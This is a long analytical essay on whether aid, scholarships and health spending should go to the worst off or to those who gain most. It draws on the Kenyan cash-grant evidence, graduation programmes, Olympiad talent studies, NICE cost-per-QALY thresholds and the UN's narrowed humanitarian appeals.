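Household size predicted both deprivation and gain better than anything else the researchers knew about the households. The most deprived households had about three members on average, and those that gained most had about six. Every household received the same grant, so the smaller households got about twice as much per person.

Dividing the average gain by the average household size gives about $83 a person in the most deprived half and $67 in the most impacted half. People in the poorer households therefore seem to have gained more each, and the most impacted households gained more in total because they had more members.

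Haushofer and colleagues count the whole household's gain because each grant costs the same regardless of household size. That is the right measure for a utilitarian with a fixed budget, who would rather have six people gain $67 each than three people gain $83 each. Someone who compares claims one person at a time would choose the poorer household, whose members are worse off and gain more each. The experiment can't show what would happen if the charity paid each household according to its size.

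The larger households may have had better uses for the money. They had more adults of working age, so they could more easily spare someone for a risky venture. More of them had taken a loan in the past year (62 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of the most deprived), and slightly more had been refused one. Both suggest they knew of something worth investing in. The researchers found no sign that the larger households got ahead by working longer hours or sending less money to relatives. In the most deprived half, 36 per cent of the people interviewed were widows, three times the share in the other group.

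The pattern is different for hunger, which the researchers measured with an index combining answers about skipped meals, whole days without food and nights when people went to bed hungry. The most deprived half gained 0.14 on this index and the most impacted half 0.12, a difference well within the margin of error. The trade-off seems to return for total household food consumption, which rose by $73 in the most deprived half and $131 in the most impacted half, though this difference is also within the margin of error.

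Haushofer and colleagues prefer the total because the index is similar to a per-person measure. But a donor who gives so that people don't go to bed hungry has good reason to prefer the index. For that donor, the Kenyan results show no conflict between helping the most deprived and doing the most good.

They also caution that the district is fairly equal, that most families there have land, and that the interviews cover about two years. They warn that giving grants to those who gain most could widen existing inequalities, since widows and other people with few opportunities may gain less from one because of the disadvantages that made them poor. A small gain from cash may show that a household needs another kind of help, or help for longer, so it isn't a good reason to abandon the household.

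### Why other studies find no trade-off

In Niger, Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer (2021) compared ways of choosing recipients for a national cash programme, including a formula that predicts which households are poorest. They found no evidence that choosing the poorest reduced the programme's effects. One possible explanation is that the payments were small and regular. Poor families probably spend such payments largely on food, and the trade-off in Kenya also disappeared when the outcome was food security. Another possible explanation is that the study compared groups selected by existing methods, none of which was designed to find the households with the largest gains, so it could have missed a trade-off.

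The researchers found something similar in Kenya when they used ordinary regression, which fits a simple formula to survey data and which many agencies use to predict poverty. The half of households predicted to gain most gained $351 in consumption, hardly more than the $335 gained by the half predicted to be most deprived. The predicted gain for the first group was $821, more than twice the actual figure. An agency using this method would have done about as well by helping the poorest, so the conflict between need and gain matters in practice only if an agency can predict who will gain most.

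*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) suggests the conflict is even smaller. It uses household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, to work out how governments could best distribute cash when they know only things like what a house is made of. One set of transfers minimises the *poverty gap*, the total amount by which people fall short of the poverty line. Another maximises average log consumption. The first raises average log consumption by only 1 per cent less than the second. A utilitarian who accepts the logarithmic model would therefore lose almost nothing if the government concentrated on people below the line.

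This result depends on the assumption that each dollar given adds one dollar of income, whoever gets it. The calculation also assumes that no family invests more profitably than another and that nothing carries over from one year to the next. Because it measures well-being by the logarithm of income, equal dollar gains necessarily raise the well-being of the poorest most.

The assumption of equal gains makes a large difference in the Kenyan study. If both halves had gained $310, the average for all households, a planner using logarithms would have valued the gain about 1.8 times as highly in the most deprived half. With the gains the researchers measured, the ratio falls to about 1.1.

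The two kinds of help also have different purposes. The 2026 calculation concerns yearly support that tops up what people can consume, and for that purpose treating a dollar as a dollar is sensible. GiveDirectly's grant came once, so its effect two years later depended on what the household had managed to build with it. Regular income support probably does most for the poorest. A single payment meant to start a business may not. (A later section takes up the cost of finding poor households.)

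### Help that is too small to last

BRAC, a charity founded in Bangladesh, developed a programme for women too poor to make use of small loans. Each woman receives something that can earn money, usually a cow, along with training, regular visits and an allowance to live on until it brings in income. People who work in aid call programmes like this *graduation programmes*, because they are meant to leave people able to manage without further help.

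In 2015 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues published trials of this approach covering more than 10,000 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. A year after all help ended, households that received it consumed about 5 per cent more than similar households that didn't. The gains were worth more than the programme cost in every country except Honduras, where many families chose chickens and disease killed most of the birds. In West Bengal, Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Garima Sharma found that the gains kept growing for seven years and were still there after ten.

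This is strong evidence that the very poorest can use help well. It doesn't show that they gain more than other people, because the programmes deliberately enrolled hardly anyone else.

*Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), by Clare Balboni and colleagues, followed women in BRAC's programme in Bangladesh for 11 years and suggests why the amount matters. The women received cows of similar value but started with different amounts of other property. Those with assets above roughly $500 after the gift tended to keep gaining assets, while those below that level tended to lose them. The gift lifted about two-thirds of the women above that level.

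Economists call this a *poverty trap*. A cow isn't much use to someone who can't afford feed or a shed, and a woman who has to sell hers in a bad month is back where she began. The women's original property was not randomly assigned, so those above the threshold may have had other advantages. Aart Kraay and David McKenzie reviewed the wider evidence in 2014 and thought such traps were rare. The Bangladeshi evidence is among the best for them, but it comes from one programme.

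Where a trap does exist, who gains depends on the size of the grant. Suppose that households with fewer than 10 units of assets always slide back to 2, while those with 10 or more always climb to 20. Rina has 2 units, Shila has 7 and Tara has 12. Without help, Rina and Shila each end up with 2 and Tara ends up with 20.

| | Long-run gain from a grant of 4 | Long-run gain from a grant of 9 |
|---|---|---|
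| Rina, starting at 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Shila, starting at 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Tara, starting at 12 | 0 | 0 |

With the larger grant, Rina gains as much as Shila and far more than Tara. But an evaluator who tested only the small grant would conclude that the poorest can't benefit, and might recommend leaving her out. When a trial gives everyone the same amount, it can't show whether the people who gained little needed more help or would have gained little from any amount. This limit applies to the Kenyan experiment, even though its grant was large.

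However, a utilitarian would choose to help women like Shila. With 36 units to spend, a charity could give 4 each to nine women like Shila, who would gain 162 units in total, or 9 each to four women like Rina, who would gain 72. Prioritarians could still choose Rina, but only if they gave each unit of her gain more than 2.25 times the weight of a unit of Shila's. If the charity split its 36 units into nine small grants for women like Rina, perhaps to reach as many of the poorest as possible, it would do no lasting good.

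The size of a payment matters even without a poverty trap if the aim is to get people over a poverty line. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates that a simple scheme that gives each household either a fixed sum or nothing could work, but would cost more than one with varying payments. The sums that real programmes pay, however, are too small to lift more than a few households over the line. They may still help people who stay below it a great deal.

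### What agencies go by

In China, the Minimum Living Standard Guarantee, or Dibao, tops up the incomes of households below a local threshold. Liu, Ling and Lin (2026), in *Who Is Prioritized?*, examined 3,102 households that didn't receive it in 2017. Two years later, 265 of them did. The paper looked for the formula that best explained which households began receiving Dibao, using seven household characteristics (including income) and the program's predicted effect on each household's spending on food and education.

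They then removed parts of the formula and let the rest adjust. When they no longer allowed low income to raise a household's priority, the formula lost about 34 per cent of its improvement in fit. It lost only about 5 per cent when they did the same with the education of the household head, and about 4 per cent when they dropped both predicted gains. Officials evidently go by current hardship, as the rules require.

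The last figure understates how much gains matter, because Liu and colleagues predicted gains from the same seven characteristics already in the formula. If large households gain more, for instance, the formula can still favor them for their size after the predicted gains are removed. The study also can't show that choosing recipients by hardship reduces the total benefit, since it covers who received Dibao and not whether other people would have gained more from it.

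People with local knowledge sometimes direct help away from the poorest. Maria Pia Basurto and colleagues found that Malawian chiefs, who know whose fields are worth fertilising, tended to give subsidised farm supplies to households that could get more out of them than the households a poverty formula would pick. It is easier to see why the neediest household may not gain most from farm supplies than from food.

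Employment services often assume that the worst off gain most from help. Many predict how long each person will be out of work and send those with the worst prospects to training or job-search classes first. Kentucky scored people this way in the 1990s, and officials drew lots when there weren't enough places for everyone with the same score. This let Dan Black and colleagues (2003) measure the service's effect at different scores. People called in claimed benefits for about two weeks less on average, but the effect didn't rise steadily with the predicted length of unemployment. Much of it came from people who stopped claiming soon after they received the letter calling them in, before they had attended anything.

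A 60-year-old miner whose pit has closed may face two years without work whether or not he learns to write a better CV. A younger clerk who would otherwise be out of work for four months may find a job in two with the same help. The score measures how bad things will be without help, so it identifies need reasonably well but is a poor guide to how much someone would benefit.

A service could try to predict gains instead, but its staff might not follow the advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly selected caseworkers received recommendations based on the estimated effect of each programme on each jobseeker, but largely ignored them.

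Predicting gains can also be unfair in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose that in each of two towns, 30 per cent of unemployed people would find work only if they got training. In the first town, good records make it possible to identify a quarter of the unemployed as having a 90 per cent chance of benefiting, while everyone else has a 10 per cent chance. In the second town the records are useless, so everyone's chance is put at 30 per cent. If training goes only to people with at least a 50 per cent chance of benefiting, it reaches three-quarters of those it could help in the first town and none in the second. Kallus and Zhou show that an auditor usually can't measure such a disparity from the results, because nobody learns whom the training would have helped. The auditor can calculate it by assuming that training never prevents anyone from finding work, but the data can't confirm that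 assumption.

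## Whether gains at the top reach everyone else

The studies of cash grants and job training counted only what recipients and their households gained. Someone who gives Cleo the place for Ana's sake expects some of Cleo's gain to spill over to Ana. Under maximin, that spillover has to be worth more to Ana than the 4 units she gives up. Economists have looked for such spillovers in countries' economic growth and in the careers of gifted teenagers.

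### Top performers and economic growth

*Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2012) compares the economic growth of 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with their pupils' results in international maths and science tests. It puts all the tests on one scale, on which pupils in rich countries average about 500. It counts pupils who score at least 400 as having basic skills and those who score at least 600 as top performers. In the median country, 86 per cent of pupils had basic skills and 5 per cent were top performers.

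They then fitted a formula in which *B* is the share of pupils with basic skills and *T* the share of top performers:

annual growth = 2.732 × *B* + 12.880 × *T* + terms for income and schooling in 1960

Annual growth is about 0.27 percentage points faster when ten more pupils in every hundred have basic skills, and about 1.29 points faster when ten more are top performers. But countries differ much less in their share of top performers, so a ten-point rise in that share would be very large. Half a standard deviation across countries is about 10 points for basic skills and 2.5 points for top performers, and either change goes with roughly 0.3 points of extra growth a year.

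Top performers seem to matter more for growth in poorer countries. When Hanushek and Woessmann let the effect vary with income, 2.5 more top performers per hundred pupils were associated with 0.21 points of extra growth in a country with average income in 1960, 0.32 points in a country $2,000 poorer, and 0.10 points in one $2,000 richer. They argue that a poor country can grow quickly by copying foreign technology, but needs people who understand it.

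The two kinds of skill may also strengthen each other, since an engineer who opens a factory needs workers who can read the instructions. In one version of the formula, extra top performers were associated with twice as much growth where the share of pupils with basic skills was ten points above average. But this evidence is weak, because the estimate was only 1.5 times its standard error in one version and 1.9 times in another, and researchers usually want about twice.

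Fifty countries are too few to separate the two effects with confidence, especially as countries with many top performers usually have many pupils with basic skills too. When Hanushek and Woessmann added measures such as property rights and openness to trade, the coefficient on basic skills fell from 2.7 to 1.0, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the coefficient on top performers barely changed. Basic education may have little effect on growth, or, as they suggest, it may work by improving a country's institutions. In a separate study of only rich countries, they found that basic skills mattered more than advanced ones.

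One test of whether skills cause growth looked at immigrants to the United States. Those from countries with higher test scores earned more if they had gone to school in those countries, but not if they had arrived before starting school. This is good evidence that learning raises earnings. But the comparison uses each country's average score, so it can't show whether growth depends more on pupils at the top or at the bottom.

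Some poor countries have hardly any top students. In *There Is a Learning Crisis at the Top, Too*, Pritchett estimates that only five of Zambia's 360,000 fifteen-year-olds read at a level that about 30 per cent reach in rich countries. He warns against taking the number literally, because the sample may have missed a few elite schools. But Vietnam, also a developing country, has about 161,000 such readers. Even the children of rich Zambians apparently get a poor education, so better ordinary teaching would be the first step towards helping either the weakest or the strongest students.

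### Two school reforms in Europe

*The Economic Benefits of Improving Educational Achievement in the European Union* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2019) projects how much several school reforms would add to the output of the EU's 28 members up to 2100. Its money figures are present values of the extra output, with future gains discounted at 3 per cent a year.

| Goal in every country | Rise in average test score | Rise in long-run annual growth | Present value | Share of future output |
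|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pupils have basic skills | 16.2 points | 0.32 points | €37.9 trillion | 3.9% |
| At most 15% lack basic skills | 2.6 points | 0.05 points | €5.2 trillion | 0.5% |
| At least 15% are top performers | 1.9 points | 0.04 points | €4.6 trillion | 0.5% |

Bringing every pupil up to basic skills looks about eight times as valuable as producing more top performers, mainly because it is a much bigger reform. It would raise the skills of nearly a quarter of all pupils, some of them by a lot. The more modest goal for struggling pupils is worth hardly more than the goal for top performers.

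The projections also assume that growth depends only on the average score, so a point gained by a struggling pupil counts as much as a point gained by a brilliant one. In the average EU country, 23 per cent of pupils lacked basic skills and 8 per cent were top performers. Using the separate coefficients from the 2012 formula, bringing every pupil up to basic skills would add 0.64 percentage points to annual growth, and raising the share of top performers to 15 per cent would add 0.86. The eightfold advantage disappears once top performers have their own coefficient, though this calculation is rough because the two studies define the skill levels slightly differently and top performers seem to matter less in rich countries. Neither calculation includes the cost of the reforms.

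The case for basic skills is stronger for the world as a whole, because so many more children lack them. Gust, Hanushek and Woessmann (2024), in *Global universal basic skills*, estimate that at least two-thirds of the world's young people lack basic skills, rising to 94 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. On the same kind of projection, bringing them all up to a basic level would add about 12 per cent to the present value of the world's future output.

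### Gifted teenagers in poor countries

National averages can't show whether a particular able child would have achieved more with help. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) comes closer by following 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In this annual contest, school pupils from around the world attempt the same six new problems, so their scores are a comparable measure of talent.

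Participants from low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer mathematics papers than participants from rich countries with the same score, and their work received 56 per cent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics. (The first two figures are readings from a logarithmic scale. Exact conversion gives gaps of about 29 and 43 per cent, which are still large.)

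Weak universities and lack of money are likely causes, but Agarwal and Gaule can't rule out others. Pupils in poor countries may train harder because a medal can get them into a good university, in which case equal scores would not mean equal ability. Some medallists may have preferred better-paid work. A search for medallists' current jobs found no sign that those from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or prominent positions in industry, though people can do useful work that doesn't appear online.

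Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the whole group would have published about 10 per cent more papers if every participant had done as well as those from rich countries. Middle-income countries account for over 60 per cent of the missing papers, because low-income countries sent only 11 per cent of the participants.

Much more talent probably goes to waste before the contest. Rich countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but produced 64 per cent of the gold medallists in the study. *The Economics of Talent* (2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*, notes that about 90 per cent of young people live in developing economies, while most science Nobel laureates were born in the United States, Europe or Japan. National income is only part of the reason, since Agarwal, Gaule and Lee find in *Medal Factories* that income and population together explain about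 half of the differences between countries' results in science Olympiads and Olympic sports.

Olympiad medals are a strong sign of later success. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports that medallists in the science Olympiads, who number about 1,000 a year, win 10 per cent of the most prestigious science prizes, and win them at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Their 2024 draft put the share at 5 per cent and the ratio at 10, so the figures seem to depend a good deal on method. The draft also found that mathematics medallists accounted for most of the medallists' prizes, while biology medallists had won none.

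Counting prizes overstates how much the world gains from finding one more brilliant mathematician. The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes to at most four people every four years, so a new winner may take the place of somebody else. University posts are also limited, though new theorems are not. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that supporting talent from poor countries could push other mathematicians out of jobs, as happened to some Americans when Soviet mathematicians arrived after 1991.

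### Children who could have become inventors

The same kind of waste occurs within rich countries. *Who becomes an inventor in America* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half.

Early ability explains relatively little of the gap in invention rates between children from rich and poor families. In New York City, maths scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of it. Among children with top scores, those from rich families were much more likely to become inventors. Contact with inventors seems to matter a great deal. Children who grew up near many inventors in one field were more likely to invent in that field, and girls were more likely to do so if those inventors were women.

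A gap this large implies that most of the missing inventors come from ordinary or poor families. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 children from the richest 1 per cent of families become inventors, and 0.8 in every 1,000 from the poorer half. Out of a million children, 80 from the richest 1 per cent would become inventors, and 400 from the poorer half. Closing a tenth of the gap would add 360 inventors from the poorer half, more than four times the total from the richest 1 per cent.

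A funder who wants more discoveries and one who wants to help disadvantaged children will often choose the same child, but their goals overlap only partly. A family in the poorer half of the United States is usually well off by world standards, and a teenager who reaches an Olympiad from a poor country has already had unusual help. The worst-off children may be malnourished or out of school, and no contest will find them. Hanushek and Woessmann suggest that teaching everyone basic skills may be necessary to discover who could become a top performer, in which case primary schools also help find talent.

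### Who keeps the value of an invention

Finding Cleo helps Ana only if Cleo doesn't keep most of what her work is worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. He compared productivity growth in the United States between 1948 and 2001 with the profits firms earned above a normal return. On his figures, innovators capture about 7 per cent at first, but this share falls by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up, to less than 1 per cent after a decade.

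This partly answers Du Bois, who came to doubt that educated people would willingly use their talents for others. If rivals can copy a cheaper water pump, its price will fall even if its inventor is selfish. Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy, and it depends on how much productivity growth is due to innovation. But even if innovators kept ten times the share he estimated, more than three-quarters of the value would still go to other people.

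The other people who gain need not be poor. Xavier Jaravel studied prices in American shops between 2004 and 2015, adjusting for new and better products. Prices rose about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones, largely because companies were developing products for customers with more and more to spend. The pattern is more extreme in medicine. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis.

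Economic growth in general does better. David Dollar, Tatjana Kleineberg and Aart Kraay examined data from more than 100 countries and found that the incomes of the poorest fifth grew, on average, at about the same rate as everybody else's. Most of the extra money still goes to the rich, though on the logarithmic model rich and poor gain equally in well-being. In some countries, however, growth did much less for people at the bottom.

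### How long poor people wait

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn traced the spread of 15 technologies through 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the delay was shorter for newer technologies. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon a technology arrived but falling further behind in how widely people used it.

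A delay of 45 years matters even if the benefits eventually arrive, because Ana may well be dead by then. If poor people's incomes grow by 2 per cent a year in the meantime, those who do benefit will have about 2.4 times her current income. A prioritarian would therefore give their gains less weight than equal gains to her.

A treatment can be slow to reach poor patients even after scientists have developed it. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries, but they cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. The Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year in 2001, yet at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the several million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were receiving it. A donor who wanted to help these patients would probably have done more by buying existing drugs than by training another virologist.

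High-yielding rice and wheat reached poor farmers much faster, because governments and charitable foundations paid plant breeders to develop crops for them. Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated that if these crops had come ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010. This is about the best evidence there is that expert work can greatly benefit the poor. It supports paying for research on their problems more than backing talent and hoping the benefits spread.

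### When somebody else would have done it

Even the plant breeders may only have sped up advances that others would have made later. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed.

Darwin had written out a sketch of natural selection by 1842 but hadn't published the idea by 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing it. Darwin's friends presented both men's work within weeks, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared the next year. Darwin was rich, while Wallace had left school at 14 and paid for his travels by selling the animals he collected. Wallace is usually cited to show that Darwin was replaceable, but his case also shows that the replacement may be someone with far less money, who could easily have missed the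 chance.

Lists of double discoveries don't show how common they are, because they leave out everything that only one person found. In any case, how much one more researcher adds depends on how many others are already working on the problem. Suppose each researcher has an independent 20 per cent chance of solving it within ten years. With ten researchers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, and an eleventh raises it to 91 per cent. With only one, a second raises the chance from 20 to 36 per cent. An able person is therefore much harder to replace in a neglected field, such as research on a disease that mainly affects the poor.

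Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened in the fields of eminent life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The eminent scientists were partly replaceable, and some may have discouraged newcomers while they were alive.

### Success stories and the people they leave out

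Arguments for backing talent often rely on famous examples. The 2024 draft by Agarwal and colleagues opens with Einstein and mentions Grigori Perelman, an Olympiad gold medallist who proved the Poincaré conjecture. Such examples leave out gifted people who achieved little of note.

The Olympiad studies avoid this mistake by starting with all participants or medallists. Only 22 per cent of the mathematics participants earned a doctorate in the subject, and 0.2 per cent won a Fields Medal. Even among gold medallists in mathematics, about 97 in 100 never win a major science prize. Early tests also miss some people who later excel. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman chose about 1,500 Californian children for a study of high intelligence. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whose scores were too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did.

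A scholarship scheme can be worthwhile even if many of its scholars disappoint, provided that the successes are valuable enough and the scheme causes some of them. A medallist's later success isn't enough to show that the scholarship helped, because medals predict success. Suppose a £100,000 scholarship raises a medallist's chance of making a major discovery from 2 to 3 in 100. Each additional discovery would then cost £10 million, and the scheme would have caused only a third of the discoveries its scholars made.

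*Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) provides the best test of whether help makes a difference. The researchers randomly assigned 620 gifted pupils from 44 countries to take an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, or to study equivalent materials on their own. A charity that the two researchers co-founded ran the programme. Pupils given a place on the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher in the final exam, a modest gain. About half of them barely took part, and only 15 per cent stayed fully engaged. The researchers estimate a gain of about 0.66 standard deviations for this fully engaged group.

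The pupils who gained most started out stronger, or lived in capital cities or in countries with a strong tradition of advanced mathematics training. Offering everyone the same course could therefore widen the gap between a boy in a capital city and an equally gifted girl in a remote village. She may need a teacher or time free from other work as well as the course. The trial measured exam results, so it doesn't show how many of these pupils will go on to discover anything.

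### Elites who protect their position

Able people can also use their advantages to keep others out. In medieval Venice, a contract called the *colleganza* let merchants without money of their own trade overseas with an investor's capital, and many newcomers grew rich. Diego Puga and Daniel Trefler describe how the most powerful families then made seats in the city's parliament largely hereditary after 1297 and later restricted the most profitable trade to themselves.

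Modern firms sometimes behave similarly. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti found that market leaders in Italy were more likely than their competitors to employ local politicians, but less likely to innovate. Talented people's career choices may matter too. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny reported in 1991 that countries with more engineering students grew faster, while those with more law students grew more slowly. They argued that some talented people get rich by taking wealth from others instead of creating it. Their comparison can't prove this, since slow-growing countries may differ in many other ways.

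This is a strong objection to helping people who already hold the best positions, because extra money or influence may help them shut out competitors. It is much weaker against a scholarship for a gifted child from a poor family, who would be one of those competitors. She might try to shut out others once she succeeds, as some of the Venetian newcomers did, but that is a reason to keep the route open for others rather than to deny her the scholarship.

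## What each choice displaces and who bears the loss

A scholarship for a gifted girl and a cash grant for a widow both use money that could have helped somebody else. A charity can introduce its donors to the girl or the widow, but it usually doesn't know who went without. Economists have tried hardest to count such losses in England's health service, which has a limited budget and good records of spending and deaths.

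### What a little more money buys

Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, and his colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2015. They asked how many QALYs, or years of life weighted by health, the service gains or loses when its budget changes slightly. In 2008, 152 local bodies recorded their spending on 23 categories of illness, such as cancer and circulatory disease. The researchers used these records in three steps:

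1. They estimated how much of any extra money the local bodies put into each category.
2. They estimated how far extra spending on a disease reduced deaths from it. Places with sicker people get more money, so a simple comparison could make spending look harmful. To avoid this, the researchers used social characteristics of each area that they assumed could affect deaths only through spending.
3. They converted the deaths avoided into years of life, and those years into QALYs, using data on how much each disease reduces quality of life.

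By one estimate, an extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) cost the health service about £13,000. At that rate, an extra £10 million buys around 770 QALYs. If the service spends £10 million on a new drug instead, it has to cut other care to pay for it, and patients elsewhere lose about that many QALYs.

The third step is probably the weakest. The researchers could link spending to deaths in only some of the categories, so they had to assume that spending does similar good for conditions that rarely kill, such as depression. The assumption about social characteristics is also hard to check. But later studies using other methods have also put the cost of a QALY well below £20,000.

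NICE compares a drug's cost per QALY with a threshold. In April 2026, on the government's instructions, it raised the threshold for most drugs from between £20,000 and £30,000 to between £25,000 and £35,000. According to BMJ Group, the change was part of a deal that keeps British medicines free of American tariffs for three years. NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold to add three to five.

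Suppose one of these drugs costs £16,500 more per patient than current care and adds half a QALY. That is £33,000 per QALY, above the old range but within the new one. If 1,000 patients take the drug, they gain 500 QALYs and the service spends an extra £16.5 million. The loss to other patients depends on what that money would have produced.

| Cost of a QALY elsewhere in the service | QALYs lost | Net effect |
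|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | 1,269 | −769 |
| £20,000 | 825 | −325 |
| £33,000 | 500 | 0 |
| £44,000 | 375 | +125 |

On Claxton's estimate, approving the drug does more harm than good, and the manufacturer would have to bring the extra cost down to £6,500 per patient for the service to break even. A prioritarian could still approve it at the full price, but only by giving each QALY gained about 2.5 times the weight of each QALY lost. That is hard to justify when nobody knows who the losers are, since some of them may be sicker than the drug's patients. (NICE's severity modifier gives extra weight only to the patients who would take the drug.)

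The gap is much wider for very rare diseases, where NICE accepts costs of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. At £300,000, other patients lose about 23 QALYs for each one gained.

### The dispute over the drug deal

The trade deal also makes existing medicines more expensive. Drug companies pay the health service a rebate on their sales of branded medicines, and Becaris Publishing reports that the deal cuts the rate from 23 to 14.5 per cent. For every £100 of sales, the service will therefore pay £85.50 instead of £77, which is 11 per cent more for the same medicines with no health gain.

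Cross, Claxton and Hill argue in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the deal will cause thousands of excess deaths. A critical reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, gives their estimate as 229,000 by 2036 and objects that this total is at least as uncertain as the contested estimate of opportunity cost behind it. That is a good reason to distrust the exact number, but a much weaker reason to think the deal will cause no deaths. If a marginal QALY costs £26,000 instead of £13,000, for example, the estimated number of deaths falls by roughly half.

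Claxton's figure of £13,000 per QALY reflects how the service tends to spend extra money, and it could sometimes spend it better. Bangor University (2026) cites York research suggesting that the £3 billion or so that the deal is expected to cost could instead produce 618,000 QALYs through prevention, at under £5,000 each. That is about three times as many as the same money would produce through treatment. If opportunity cost means the best alternative given up, the true loss may be larger than Claxton's estimate implies.

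### Whether the losers are worse off than the gainers

Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which Richard Cookson and colleagues set out in a 2020 handbook, estimates how much health each social group gains or loses when a treatment is funded. A total of QALYs doesn't show this. An analyst works out how the treatment's benefits fall across the population, does the same for the health lost because the money isn't spent on other care, and subtracts the losses from the benefits. The analyst can then ask how much priority to the worse off would change the decision.

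James Love-Koh and colleagues estimated that when the health service has less to spend, the poorest fifth of English neighbourhoods bear about a quarter of the health loss and the richest fifth about a seventh. The table applies similar shares to two programmes: the drug from the earlier example, with its benefits spread evenly, and an imaginary stop-smoking service that costs £13 million and works mainly in poor areas. Each cell shows the QALYs gained, the QALYs lost and the difference.

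| Neighbourhoods | New drug | Stop-smoking service |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 100 − 330 = −230 | 400 − 260 = +140 |
| Second fifth | 100 − 279 = −179 | 240 − 220 = +20 |
| Middle fifth | 100 − 279 = −179 | 160 − 220 = −60 |
| Fourth fifth | 100 − 203 = −103 | 100 − 160 = −60 |
| Richest fifth | 100 − 178 = −78 | 60 − 140 = −80 |
| Everyone | −769 | −40 |

When we count what the drug displaces, the poorest fifth lose about three times as much health as the richest fifth, although the drug looks neutral between rich and poor when we leave displacement out. Utilitarians and prioritarians should therefore both reject it.

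Prioritarians may disagree about the stop-smoking service. The two poorest fifths gain 160 QALYs from it and everyone else loses 200, so total health falls by 40. A prioritarian should fund it if a QALY for the gainers counts more than 1.25 times as much as one for the losers. Suppose the gainers can expect 64 healthy years over their lives and the losers 73. If a prioritarian values lifetime health *w* by its logarithm, the ratio is 1.14, so they would turn the service down. If they use −1/*w* instead, the ratio is 1.30, which is just enough to fund it.

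This method also has a flaw, because a neighbourhood is a crude guide to how well off someone is. It counts a rich woman dying young in a pleasant suburb among the best off. It is still better than looking only at the patients who get a treatment. NICE allows a higher price where a disease involves significant health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. That may be fair to those patients, but the higher price displaces more care, and some of the people who lose that care will be poor.

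### Aid appeals after the cuts of 2025

Humanitarian agencies had to make similar choices quickly. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid and later cancelled much of it, and several European governments also made cuts. Germany reduced its humanitarian budget by 53 per cent, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council. In June the United Nations narrowed its worldwide appeal to the people in gravest danger, a step it called "hyper-prioritisation".

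The table shows the appeals since then. The numbers of people for 2025 come from *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025), a briefing by ALNAP, a research network of aid organisations. The 2026 numbers come from *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* by OCHA, the UN office that coordinates the appeals. The 2027 numbers come from *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) in Hürriyet Daily News.

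| Appeal | People in need | People targeted | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, before narrowing | About 300 million | 181 million | About $44 billion |
| 2025, narrowed | About 300 million | 116 million | $29 billion |
| 2026 | 239 million | 135 million | $33 billion |
| 2026, most urgent part | | 87 million | $23 billion |
| 2027 | 234 million | 148 million | $37 billion |

All five versions come to about $250 per person targeted, so the UN narrowed its appeals mainly by leaving people out, not by planning to give each person less.

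The fall in the number of people counted as in need is misleading, because a family can drop out of the count without being any better off. OCHA attributed the 2026 figure to "more focused analysis, rather than a reduction in suffering", and ALNAP found the basis for the new method unclear. Stricter definitions had already cut the count by a quarter between the 2023 and 2025 plans.

Targets are also a poor guide to who gets help. allAfrica (2026) reports that agencies reached 95 million people in 2026, 40 million fewer than they had aimed to. Another 31 million people with severe needs got no aid because agencies lacked money and access, so even a strict rule of helping the worst off first didn't protect everyone at the bottom.

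ALNAP describes some of what agencies dropped. Treatment centres for moderately malnourished children closed, which made children more likely to go untreated until they were acutely malnourished. Cholera broke out in places where water and sanitation programmes had stopped abruptly. In Somalia, the number of sites giving out supplementary food fell from 617 to 300, partly because development programmes closed too.

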